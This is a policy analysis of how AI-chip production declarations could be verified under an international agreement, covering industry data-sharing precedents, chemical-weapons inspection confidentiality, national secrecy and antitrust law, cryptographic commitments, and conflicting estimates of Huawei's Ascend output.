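In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world to fill in a questionnaire by 8 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked producers which products had the largest backlog of orders, where they made and packaged each one, and who its top three customers were. It also asked about inventories, spare capacity and plans to expand. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

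Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea resisted a US request for chip supply chain data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). TSMC said in October that it would not hand over confidential client information, as Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021) reported. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use a defence production law to compel answers. South Korean companies negotiated with the US government over how much to submit, according to The Japan Times (2021).

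The companies eventually responded but left out customer information. TSMC said it had disclosed no confidential information about its customers, Taipei Times (2021) reported. Samsung cited its contracts as the reason for the omission and said it had consulted the department first, according to BNN Bloomberg.

The US Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, including from nearly every major chip producer (*Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, 2022). It published medians and general findings, such as that buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. The department also said it would follow up with companies whose answers were less complete than their peers'.

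This is moderately encouraging for a production declaration, because most of the industry answered a foreign government's questions within about six weeks, without a treaty. But the department was looking for bottlenecks, so it could use medians and incomplete answers. Inspectors counting chips would need exact and complete figures. They would also need the missing customer data to compare a foundry's list with the designers' orders. A binding law would probably get more of that data, because confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

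Shen reported in *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* that industry watchers in China feared the data would put Chinese companies at a disadvantage and help the United States target sanctions.

### Why the industry stopped pooling capacity figures

Chipmakers used to share capacity figures voluntarily. The Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) programme combined its members' figures into a quarterly report, which the US Semiconductor Industry Association published. When the report began in the 1990s, it covered 88 percent of the world's capacity.

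In 2011, three Taiwanese companies left the Semiconductor Industry Association's fab capacity survey: the foundries TSMC and UMC, and the memory maker Nanya. Coverage fell from 70 percent to 57 percent, and the association ended the report in early 2012, according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012). TSMC said that its detailed capacity, such as the split by process, was a trade secret. UMC said it left because the results would have reflected "a data pool of one", since it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey.

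UMC's explanation shows how a voluntary data pool can collapse. Once a large member leaves, the totals reveal more about the members that stay, which gives them a reason to leave too. A treaty could prevent this by requiring every company to report.

TSMC's objection did not cover its total capacity, which the company still publishes. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) noted that analysts could add the public TSMC and UMC figures back to the SICAS total, although most of the detailed categories were no longer comparable with earlier quarters. Unfortunately, the split by process is what matters for an AI agreement.

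The industry association SEMI still collects confidential figures from companies that sell chipmaking equipment and materials. It gives participants the totals and does not track market shares. It lists no programme for fab capacity.

Chip associations from China, Taiwan (under the name "Chinese Taipei"), South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States also pool data on emissions and workplace safety, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2026). China's and Taiwan's chip industries therefore already contribute figures to the same body, although production figures would be far more sensitive.

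### How the chemical inspectors keep secrets

Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its drafters devoted an annex to confidentiality. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated information they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant.

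The treaty also limits what other governments learn. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals declares its exact capacity and yearly amounts, but the list that other states can request omits both and gives the plant's name, location, main activities and chemicals, according to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Under the same rule, Washington and Beijing could learn that Northlake makes AI dies on a 5-nanometre process, but only the inspectors would know that it made 252,000 of them.

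That would suit Northlake, but it conflicts with Scher and colleagues' plan for the United States and China each to verify compliance independently. A possible compromise is a reading room where a few named officials from each country could read the exact figures without copying them. It would protect long documents such as tool lists better than it would protect yields, since a single figure like 70 percent is easy to remember.

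Governments could also abuse secrecy rules. Under the confidentiality policy in OPCW (2017), officials are to consider whether disclosure would harm a company or give another company a selective advantage, but states may not use a confidential label to conceal a violation.

If an inspector leaks confidential information, the OPCW's director-general must investigate, can discipline the inspector and can waive their legal immunity in serious cases. But the organisation is not liable for what its staff leak. A foundry could lose billions of dollars if its newest process reached a competitor, so chipmakers would probably ask for a compensation fund.

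A special commission hears confidentiality disputes between a state and the OPCW. In 2024 its members planned to practise conciliation and arbitration on a mock case, according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). She described the commission as ready "if called upon", which suggests that real disputes are rare.

### Taiwanese and South Korean law

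Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish economic espionage. Anyone who passes trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to a foreign power can go to prison for five to twelve years. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, included manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, and some kinds of advanced packaging. A wafer count is probably not one of these technologies. But since TSMC regards its capacity by process as a trade secret, an employee filling in a declaration would want the law to explicitly permit the disclosure.

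South Korea has a similar list of national core technologies, which includes advanced DRAM design and manufacturing. Companies must notify the government or get its approval before exporting these technologies. Since 2020, the law has also generally barred public bodies from disclosing information about them. The South Korean government would make the declaration, so it would need to establish that a confidential report to inspectors was legal.

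Declaring a list of installed tools or a floor plan could be a bigger legal problem than declaring the number of wafers, judging by a 2018 dispute. Former Samsung workers who had fallen ill wanted the company's reports on chemical hazards in its chip plants. A government committee concluded that the reports contained national core technology, because a competitor could learn about the manufacturing process from details such as the chemicals and the plant layout.

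### Could declarations help a cartel?

Competition law would be a problem even if every company were willing to share its figures. When a few companies dominate a market, they can raise prices by all making less. Such arrangements often break down because each company is tempted to secretly make more, and the others can't tell which ones are doing so. Sharing production figures checked by inspectors would let them find out.

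Memory makers have formed a cartel before. In 2010 the European Commission found that ten DRAM makers had shared secret information and coordinated prices for large computer makers between 1998 and 2002. It fined nine of them a total of €331 million and gave Micron immunity for reporting the cartel. In US cases over much the same conduct, Samsung paid $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Today's three main HBM makers, Samsung, SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) and Micron, all took part.

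That cartel exchanged information about prices, which a production declaration would not contain. But the European Commission has also acted against exchanges that did not include prices. In 1992 it prohibited tractor makers in the United Kingdom from sharing detailed sales data, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998.

Companies can also restrain output without any agreement, by watching one another. American buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron over limits on DRAM supply in 2016 and 2017. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, agreeing that the buyers had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy. If declarations made rivals' output easier to follow, prices could rise without anyone breaking the law.

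Chip companies are careful about sharing information with competitors, and antitrust lawyers were present throughout the World Semiconductor Council's meeting in June 2026. Reporting capacity to inspectors should not in itself break antitrust law, because it isn't an agreement between competitors. The risk arises if the figures reach other chip companies, perhaps through a government that wants to help its own industry.

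### Delays, totals and auditors

The simplest remedy is to publish figures late. This works well for data on customers' orders, which loses most of its commercial value once the chips are on sale. It works less well for capacity, because a fab that could make 30,000 wafers last quarter can probably still make about 30,000. Inspectors need current figures, so any delay should apply only to publication.

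Publishing only national totals would do little to hide each company's HBM output. If South Korea published a total of 18 million stacks for a quarter and Samsung had made 6 million of them, Samsung could work out that SK Hynix had made the other 12 million. A Japanese total would probably be Micron's output alone. National totals like those in the chemical treaty should therefore go only to inspectors.

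Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for data exchanges in health care, which other industries also used. An outside party had to collect the data, and the figures had to be more than three months old. Each statistic also had to combine data from at least five companies, none with more than a quarter of the total. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has three main makers, so even a worldwide total would not meet the five-company minimum.

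Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, is most useful for protecting recipes. An engineer could cover an etcher's control screen while the inspector read the machine's serial number. But if the owner covered a whole machine, it might be one the fab had not declared, so the owner would need to offer another way to identify it, such as the toolmaker's delivery record.

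An outside auditor could keep customers' orders and memory shipments confidential. Southmere's packager and its memory suppliers could each send their figures to an accounting firm, which would tell inspectors only whether the figures agreed to within 1 percent. A discrepancy within that tolerance could still be significant, because 1 percent of the packager's 17.4 million stacks would be enough for 21,750 accelerators. Inspectors should choose the auditor, because a firm that depends on a chipmaker for other work has a reason not to upset it.

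### Committing to a figure in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a figure now and reveal it only if someone challenges it. It works a bit like leaving the figure with the inspectors in a sealed envelope. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a scheme of this kind for nuclear declarations, in which a state would commit to the whole declaration and reveal it in stages.

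In a toy version, Northlake takes a figure *m* and a secret random number *r*, and publishes:

commitment = the remainder when 4^*m* × 9^*r* is divided by 107

To keep the numbers small, the table counts Northlake's AI dies in units of 6,000.

| Entry | Working dies | *m* | *r* | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 30,000 | 5 | 10 | 29 |
| Production | 252,000 | 42 | 20 | 11 |
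| Shipments | 240,000 | 40 | 12 | 92 |
| Closing stock | 42,000 | 7 | 18 | 100 |

Inspectors see only the last column. If they later challenge the production figure, Northlake reveals 42 and 20, and the inspectors check that these give 11.

They can also check that the accounts balance without learning any of the figures, because multiplying two commitments adds the figures inside them. Both 29 × 11 and 92 × 100 leave a remainder of 105 when divided by 107, so opening stock plus production matches shipments plus closing stock. This works only if Northlake chooses the last random number so that 10 + 20 equals 12 + 18. A real system would also need a proof that none of the figures was negative, or a company could make false accounts balance by using a negative stock figure.

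In the toy version, a production figure of 49 with a random number of 4 also gives 11, so nobody who sees the 11 can tell whether it stands for 42 or 49. This keeps the figure secret, but it also means Northlake could claim a different figure later. Real systems use numbers so large that, although other matching pairs exist, nobody knows a practical way to find one.

Suppose Northlake actually made 294,000 working dies, or 49 units, and hid 42,000 of them. Its manager could commit to 42 units from the start. When challenged, he would reveal 42 and 20, which would give 11 as before. The accounts would also balance, because the hidden dies would not appear in them. Inspectors would have proof that the manager had not changed his figure, but the figure would still be false. They would need other evidence to discover this, such as a packager's receipts or a count of rejected dies.

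Commitments would be most useful for stopping companies from adjusting their figures to match each other's, as long as they all committed on the same day. Companies could still agree on false figures beforehand.

Inspectors could also open a random selection of old commitments, so that most figures stayed secret but any of them might be revealed. They should not wait too long, because after two years the wafers would be gone and the fab might have crushed its rejected dies, so inspectors could compare a figure only with other records.

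## Declarations by China's state-backed chipmakers

Any chipmaker might fear that a declaration would help its competitors. Chinese chipmakers would also fear that the United States would use it to find their suppliers and cut them off. Their declarations would therefore be hard to get, and outsiders would have less information to check them against.

### The Chinese production chain

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. A declaration that covered only Ascend chips would miss about half of Chinese production. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Chinese vendors shipped about 1.64 million accelerators in China in 2025, of which 812,000 were Huawei's.

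SMIC makes the processor dies. As of September 2025, it handled all of Huawei's high-volume production, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues' SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Some of that capacity goes to Huawei's phone processors and to the chip designer Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

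Huawei may also have its own fabs. Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and operates several through other companies, and cite reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. American Affairs (2026) describes a Huawei-led network of thousands of affiliated companies. Nobody outside the network seems to know how many AI dies these fabs make, if any.

Memory is the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, has three fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. But no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent samples of a recent HBM generation to Chinese chip designers, but its yields were only 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line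 since 2024.

China's packaging industry is stronger because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades. JCET and Tongfu are preparing to stack CXMT's memory dies, a step Korean memory makers do themselves. CXMT is building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, with a planned capacity of about 30,000 units a month.

### What is known about ownership

Company filings and statements establish some of the state's role. The rest comes from anonymous sources and analysts.

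| Company | Documented | Reported or estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMIC | Shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. State-owned shareholders held about a fifth at the end of 2024. | How much capacity goes to AI chips |
| Huawei | Says its employees own it through a union | Ownership of fabs through other companies |
| CXMT | Shares have traded in Shanghai since July 2026. The national chip fund is a shareholder. | HBM output and yield |
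| SwaySure, which is building a memory fab in Shenzhen | State-owned investors helped found it in 2022 | Backing from Huawei |
| JCET | The state-owned group China Resources has controlled it since 2024 | Which AI chips it packages |
| Tongfu | Filings mention DRAM and flash packaging | Work on HBM |

SMIC says it has no controlling shareholder, but state funds held about 61 percent of the company that runs its most advanced Shanghai fab after SMIC raised money for that company in 2020. The national chip fund started a third round in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

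### How many Ascends did Huawei make?

Estimates of how many advanced AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million. The lowest is from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told Congress that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

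The highest figure is not independent evidence. It comes from a report that Nvidia gave the US government while asking to sell more chips in China. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) found that the report contained no new modelling by Nvidia and relied on outside groups, including SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein.

The Commerce Department could point to a low figure as a sign that its controls worked, while Nvidia could use a high one to argue that they only helped Huawei. But these interests don't explain all the disagreement. Like Patel and colleagues, McGuire wants to keep the controls, yet his main estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, is half of theirs.

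Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* and The Japan Times reported other figures from unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.123 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half of the market.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | No figure |
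| People familiar with Huawei's plans | About 300,000 of the 910C model, and up to 1 million dies for all models | About 600,000 of the 910C, and up to 1.6 million dies for all models |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, using only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia's report | 1 million | No annual total |
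| DIGITIMES | No figure | Over 1.06 million, if Huawei's share applies to the forecast |

The range is 800,000 chips wide for 2025 and 1.75 million wide for 2026, but the 2026 range mixes forecasts with scenarios. The two estimates of likely output published in 2026, from DIGITIMES and Epoch AI, would differ by about 440,000 chips if Huawei's share were exactly half, and by less if its share were somewhat larger.

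Some of the confusion comes from estimates being copied incorrectly. McGuire says SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. But the September SemiAnalysis report by Patel and colleagues gave 805,000 for 2025, and its figure for 2026 was about the size McGuire gives for 2025.

Huawei's revenue is not enough to determine how many AI chips it produced. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $9,400 each for 800,000 chips or $37,500 each for 200,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for one of Huawei's newer models, which would give 375,000 chips. But Huawei also keeps some chips for its own cloud business, and these may not count as sales.

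### Why the estimates differ

#### Dies and chips

The Ascend 910B has one main processor die and the 910C has two. The 300,000 910Cs in the leaked plan for 2025 would use 600,000 dies. The remaining 400,000 dies could each go into a 910B, for a total of 700,000 chips. The same plan could therefore be reported as 300,000 910Cs, 700,000 chips or 1 million dies.

#### Dies from TSMC

Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained in violation of US export controls. UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定* reported that a member of Congress cited a TechInsights figure of about 3 million at a congressional hearing in July 2026. Both UDN and The Wire China call the dies "chips", but each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million are enough for only 1.45 million 910Cs, before packaging losses.

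The figure of 2.9 million working dies is plausible. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through a company called Sophgo. If each cost $10,000, that is 50,000 wafers. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, by the formula used earlier for the H100, so the order would contain 4 million dies. The yield would have to be about 72 percent for 2.9 million of them to work.

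This stock of TSMC dies makes it hard to tell how many dies SMIC can produce. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If a fifth of packages failed, these would have used about 2.5 million dies, and TSMC alone could have supplied that many. McGuire suspects that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies, whereas Patel and colleagues think SMIC was making so many that Huawei lacked the memory to use them all.

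The US government's low figure may leave out chips with foreign parts. An inspector would need to know how many TSMC dies are left.

#### Memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many were left for Huawei at the start of 2026, assuming 80 percent of packages work.

| Step | Stacks |
| --- | --- |
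| Foreign stacks bought | 13 million |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips. This estimate depends heavily on Huawei's share, which outsiders don't know. If the share were 70 percent, the stacks would be enough for 150,000 chips, and if it were 90 percent, 410,000.

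Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to its estimate because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It estimated the smuggling by looking for unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and it calls the result highly speculative.

The full estimate for 2026 consists of 430,000 910Cs, 240,000 of the new 950DT with Chinese HBM, 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM, and 750,000 of the 950PR. The 240,000 figure looks high if Tom's Hardware is right that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume by November. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, although it may not receive them all in 2026.

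The 950PR accounts for half of the total, and analysts disagree about what memory it uses. Tom's Hardware says a card built on it has 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to the cheaper kind used in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photo shows it too far from the processor dies to be HBM. If Epoch AI is right, a declaration of HBM stacks would not cover 750,000 chips, and memory makers would have to declare every type of memory they sell for AI processors.

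#### Yield

Suppose SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for the 910C, about a ninth of its estimated advanced capacity. A year's wafers would carry 4.8 million dies. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. With two dies per 910C, the wafers would supply 480,000 910Cs at a 20 percent yield and 960,000 at 40 percent, before packaging losses.

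Huawei's new design changes the calculation again. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

At a defect rate that gives the larger die a 40 percent yield, the smaller one would yield about 58 percent. A wafer also holds about 143 of the smaller dies, so it would produce 82 working dies instead of 32. An analyst who missed the change would underestimate the number of chips from each wafer by more than half.

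### Why Chinese figures are harder to check

SMIC stopped publishing its revenue by process in 2022, so nobody can repeat the calculation made earlier for TSMC. It still publishes its total capacity, which was about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. But SMIC states this capacity in eight-inch wafers, which are less than half the area of the 300-millimetre wafers used for AI chips. The year's increase equals about 44,000 of the larger wafers a month. That is nearly as much as Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's whole advanced capacity at the end of 2025, but the published total doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, is advanced capacity rather than capacity for car or appliance chips.

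Huawei is not publicly traded and does not publish sales of its Ascend chips. In autumn 2026 Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said Huawei estimated that Ascend chips had outsold Nvidia's in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* noted that the source report gave no sales figures for either company.

Sanctions give these companies a strong reason to hide their suppliers. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it. If it named a Chinese memory maker, the US government could restrict that company's access to chipmaking tools, and if it listed smuggled memory, it would expose the seller. After SemiAnalysis publicised one suspected smuggling route for HBM, the revenue of the companies involved returned to normal, and Patel and colleagues believe the trade through them stopped. Chinese buyers could reasonably expect to lose any supplier they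 declared in the same way.

Chinese law adds obstacles. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, can cover economic and technological information. Since 2023, the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security, which it does not closely define. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, companies need official permission to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A manager who answered an inspector's questions without clear authorization would take a serious risk.

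These laws protect the government's control over information, so they would not stop the government from agreeing to share it. The Data Security Law allows officials to handle foreign requests under treaties. In 2022, when Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges, Beijing ended years of refusal and let American regulators inspect the companies' audit papers in Hong Kong. A chip agreement would need similar explicit permission, preferably with protection for employees who spoke to inspectors.

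The most serious problem is that the Chinese government would be declaring the output of companies it partly owns. It also runs the customs service and the power grid, so it controls the records that might expose a false declaration. The US government has a milder conflict of interest because it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025. But American accelerators also depend on companies in Taiwan and South Korea, whose records the US government does not control.

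Until recently, Huawei's Ascend chips also used foreign dies and memory. TSMC should know how many dies it shipped to Sophgo, and Samsung should know how many memory stacks it sold to Chinese buyers. Those records could set an upper limit on much of Huawei's production through 2025. As SMIC replaces the foreign dies and CXMT replaces the foreign memory, the whole supply chain will be inside China, and outsiders will lose that check.

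### What outsiders could still check

Stock exchange filings would help inspectors check totals. CXMT and the main packaging firms publish regular accounts, and the memory maker YMTC applied for a listing in August 2026. But the filings leave out much of what inspectors would want. For example, CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, even though the company has sent out HBM samples.

Revenue is an especially bad guide to memory output when prices move quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times what it was a year earlier. Its fabs obviously did not make eight times as many wafers.

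Imported tools are more informative about HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT can buy equipment from Japanese suppliers to make HBM's vertical connections. It would also need bonders and grinding machines. Many of the best are foreign and, Epoch AI notes, largely outside American export controls. The Dutch company Besi, which makes bonders for advanced packaging, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. That suggests China is expanding its packaging capacity, though Besi's tools have other uses.

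As with scanners, foreign toolmakers' records won't show when stockpiled machines go into use, and they won't include machines that Chinese companies make themselves. The Chinese company Naura introduced its own bonder in March 2026.

### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted routine foreign inspections for decades. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original party in 1997, declared former weapons production facilities and had them destroyed under international verification. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have also visited its civilian chemical plants hundreds of times. China requires chemical companies to report their production to the government, which uses the data for its declarations. A similar reporting system could work for fabs, and the officials who handle chemical declarations already know how to host inspectors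 in working factories.

The record does not prove that China declared everything. The US State Department has said in recent annual reports that it cannot certify China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because of concerns about research on toxins and drug-based agents. As of 2025, no state had ever demanded a challenge inspection under the convention, so there is no precedent for how China would respond to a short-notice request to inspect an undeclared site.

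Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent for inspecting a fab. Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1989, China offered inspectors access to a centrifuge enrichment plant at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province. Russia supplied the centrifuges, and Chinese, Russian and IAEA experts worked out how inspectors could verify the plant without learning the machines' design. China therefore has experience admitting foreign inspectors to a plant that contains secret equipment, including equipment from another country.

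But the agreement covers only facilities that China chooses to offer, and China may withdraw them. China has built other enrichment plants with its own centrifuges, and it is not known to have opened those plants to inspectors. If a chip agreement worked this way, China could offer one SMIC fab and leave out the rest. Inspectors could confirm that the declaration for that fab was correct, but they could not tell whether China had declared all its capacity.

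China has also stopped making a voluntary declaration before. It used to report its civilian plutonium holdings to the IAEA each year, but it sent no report for any year after 2016, at least through 2025. Chip declarations should therefore be mandatory and follow a fixed schedule, so that a missing report would itself be a violation.

### Beijing's likely objections

No known Chinese official text discusses declaring chip plants, but China's positions on related subjects suggest what it would say. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. In 2021, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that criticised undue restrictions on technology exports to developing countries. Beijing would probably argue that a government that blocks sales of chipmaking tools to China has no right to ask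 how well China manages without them.

This objection has some force. Suppose CXMT truthfully declared that it had capacity for 30,000 HBM wafers a month, a yield of 25 percent and too few etchers from a certain Japanese company. American officials would know which tool was limiting production and which company to ask to stop selling it. Patel and colleagues already argue that well-designed sanctions could slow CXMT's conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM "massively", and a declaration would help officials design those sanctions.

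A truthful chip inventory could be just as damaging. According to Global Times, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November 2026 that Washington would tighten export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. If China declared smuggled Nvidia chips, it would give Washington that confirmation.

Chinese diplomats are also wary of inspections based on foreign intelligence. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in Saudi Arabia found none. A few years later, in nuclear test ban negotiations, China pushed to make inspections hard to approve. The resulting treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. China would probably want a similar vote before a challenge inspection of a suspected fab, while the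 United States would worry that the fab's owner could use the delay to remove wafers.

Beijing would also complain about unequal access. The United States could open TSMC's Arizona fab and Intel's plants to Chinese inspectors, but Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, where those inspectors would be least welcome. If American allies in Asia received the figures and China got only a summary, Beijing could reasonably call the arrangement one-sided.

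The two countries' output is also very unequal. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. A 1 percent error in Nvidia's figure would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Huawei's output. China could therefore demand much more accurate figures for TSMC's plants than the United States would need for SMIC's.

### Terms that might make declarations acceptable

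#### Reciprocal inspection

The simplest offer would be identical procedures in both countries. If inspectors could arrive at SMIC's Shanghai fab with two hours' notice, they could do the same at a fab in Arizona. Both countries could have the same number of surprise visits each year and the same right to cover secret equipment.

Inspections in Arizona would still miss most of Nvidia's production, so China would probably insist on two measures suggested earlier: American declarations of Nvidia's orders from TSMC, and third-country inspectors in Taiwan, who could compare those orders with what left the plants.

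#### Limits on using declarations for sanctions

The parties could promise not to use declared information in decisions about export licences, blacklists or prosecutions, but officials can't forget what they have read. If Washington sanctioned a toolmaker six months after its name appeared in a Chinese declaration, US officials could say they had learned of the company elsewhere.

American courts face a similar problem when they force a witness to testify in exchange for immunity. Prosecutors may still bring charges, but they must prove that their evidence did not come from the testimony. A chip agreement could use a similar rule. Before receiving China's declaration, the United States would give the inspectors a sealed list of suppliers it already suspected. It could later sanction those companies, but for several years it could not sanction any it first learned of from the declaration.

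Suppose the sealed list had 40 names and China declared 60 suppliers, including 25 on the list. The other 35 suppliers would be protected. The United States would be tempted to list every company it could think of, so the agreement would need to limit the number of names. Showing supplier names only to the inspectors would be safer still, but each government would then have to trust the inspectors' checks.

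A complete ban on sanctions would not work either. Scher and colleagues rely on export controls and sanctions to enforce their proposed treaty, so a state caught hiding a fab could not be exempt from them. The rule should protect truthful declarations and leave other states free to punish false ones. Beijing would not accept an American finding as proof of a violation, so the parties would need an agreed way to decide whether one had occurred.

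#### Amnesty for existing stocks

Huawei would be reluctant to declare TSMC dies it had obtained through Sophgo, and the companies that handled them might face penalties if it did. UDN reported that Kessler said at the July 2026 hearing that supplying advanced AI chips to front companies for restricted Chinese firms broke the rules and that the United States could investigate. An amnesty could cover any dies, memory and chips that China declared by a fixed date, but not undeclared items that inspectors found later.

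An amnesty would reward past smuggling, which many American politicians would find hard to accept. But without one, China would have good reason to leave smuggled stocks out of its declaration, and every later count of its chips would start from a false figure.

#### Memory in exchange for declarations

China could also ask for looser export controls in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if states could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need sweeping bans on sales to whole countries. The same argument could apply to parts such as HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

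If the United States allowed Samsung to sell 2 million HBM stacks a year to declared Chinese packaging plants, the plants would have enough for 250,000 Huawei 910Cs before packaging losses. Inspectors could compare the plants' declarations with Samsung's sales records. They would not have this outside count if China relied only on CXMT. Some of Huawei's output would also depend again on a company that Beijing does not control.

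The allowance would let China make more AI chips, and a larger one would increase the number quickly. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's 2026 output could exceed 5 million 910Cs if there were enough memory for all the processor dies China could make. Supporters of the current controls would object even to a small allowance, because Chinese manufacturers could use foreign memory in addition to CXMT's. The allowance would make most sense under an agreement that also limited total output or how the chips could be used.

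Congress could also undo any of these promises by passing new export controls after a president relaxes the existing ones. In late November 2026, Representative Michael McCaul said he expected bipartisan support in the next Congress for legislation on chip export controls, according to Global Times. Beijing would probably want the limits on sanctions written into American law before it named any suppliers.
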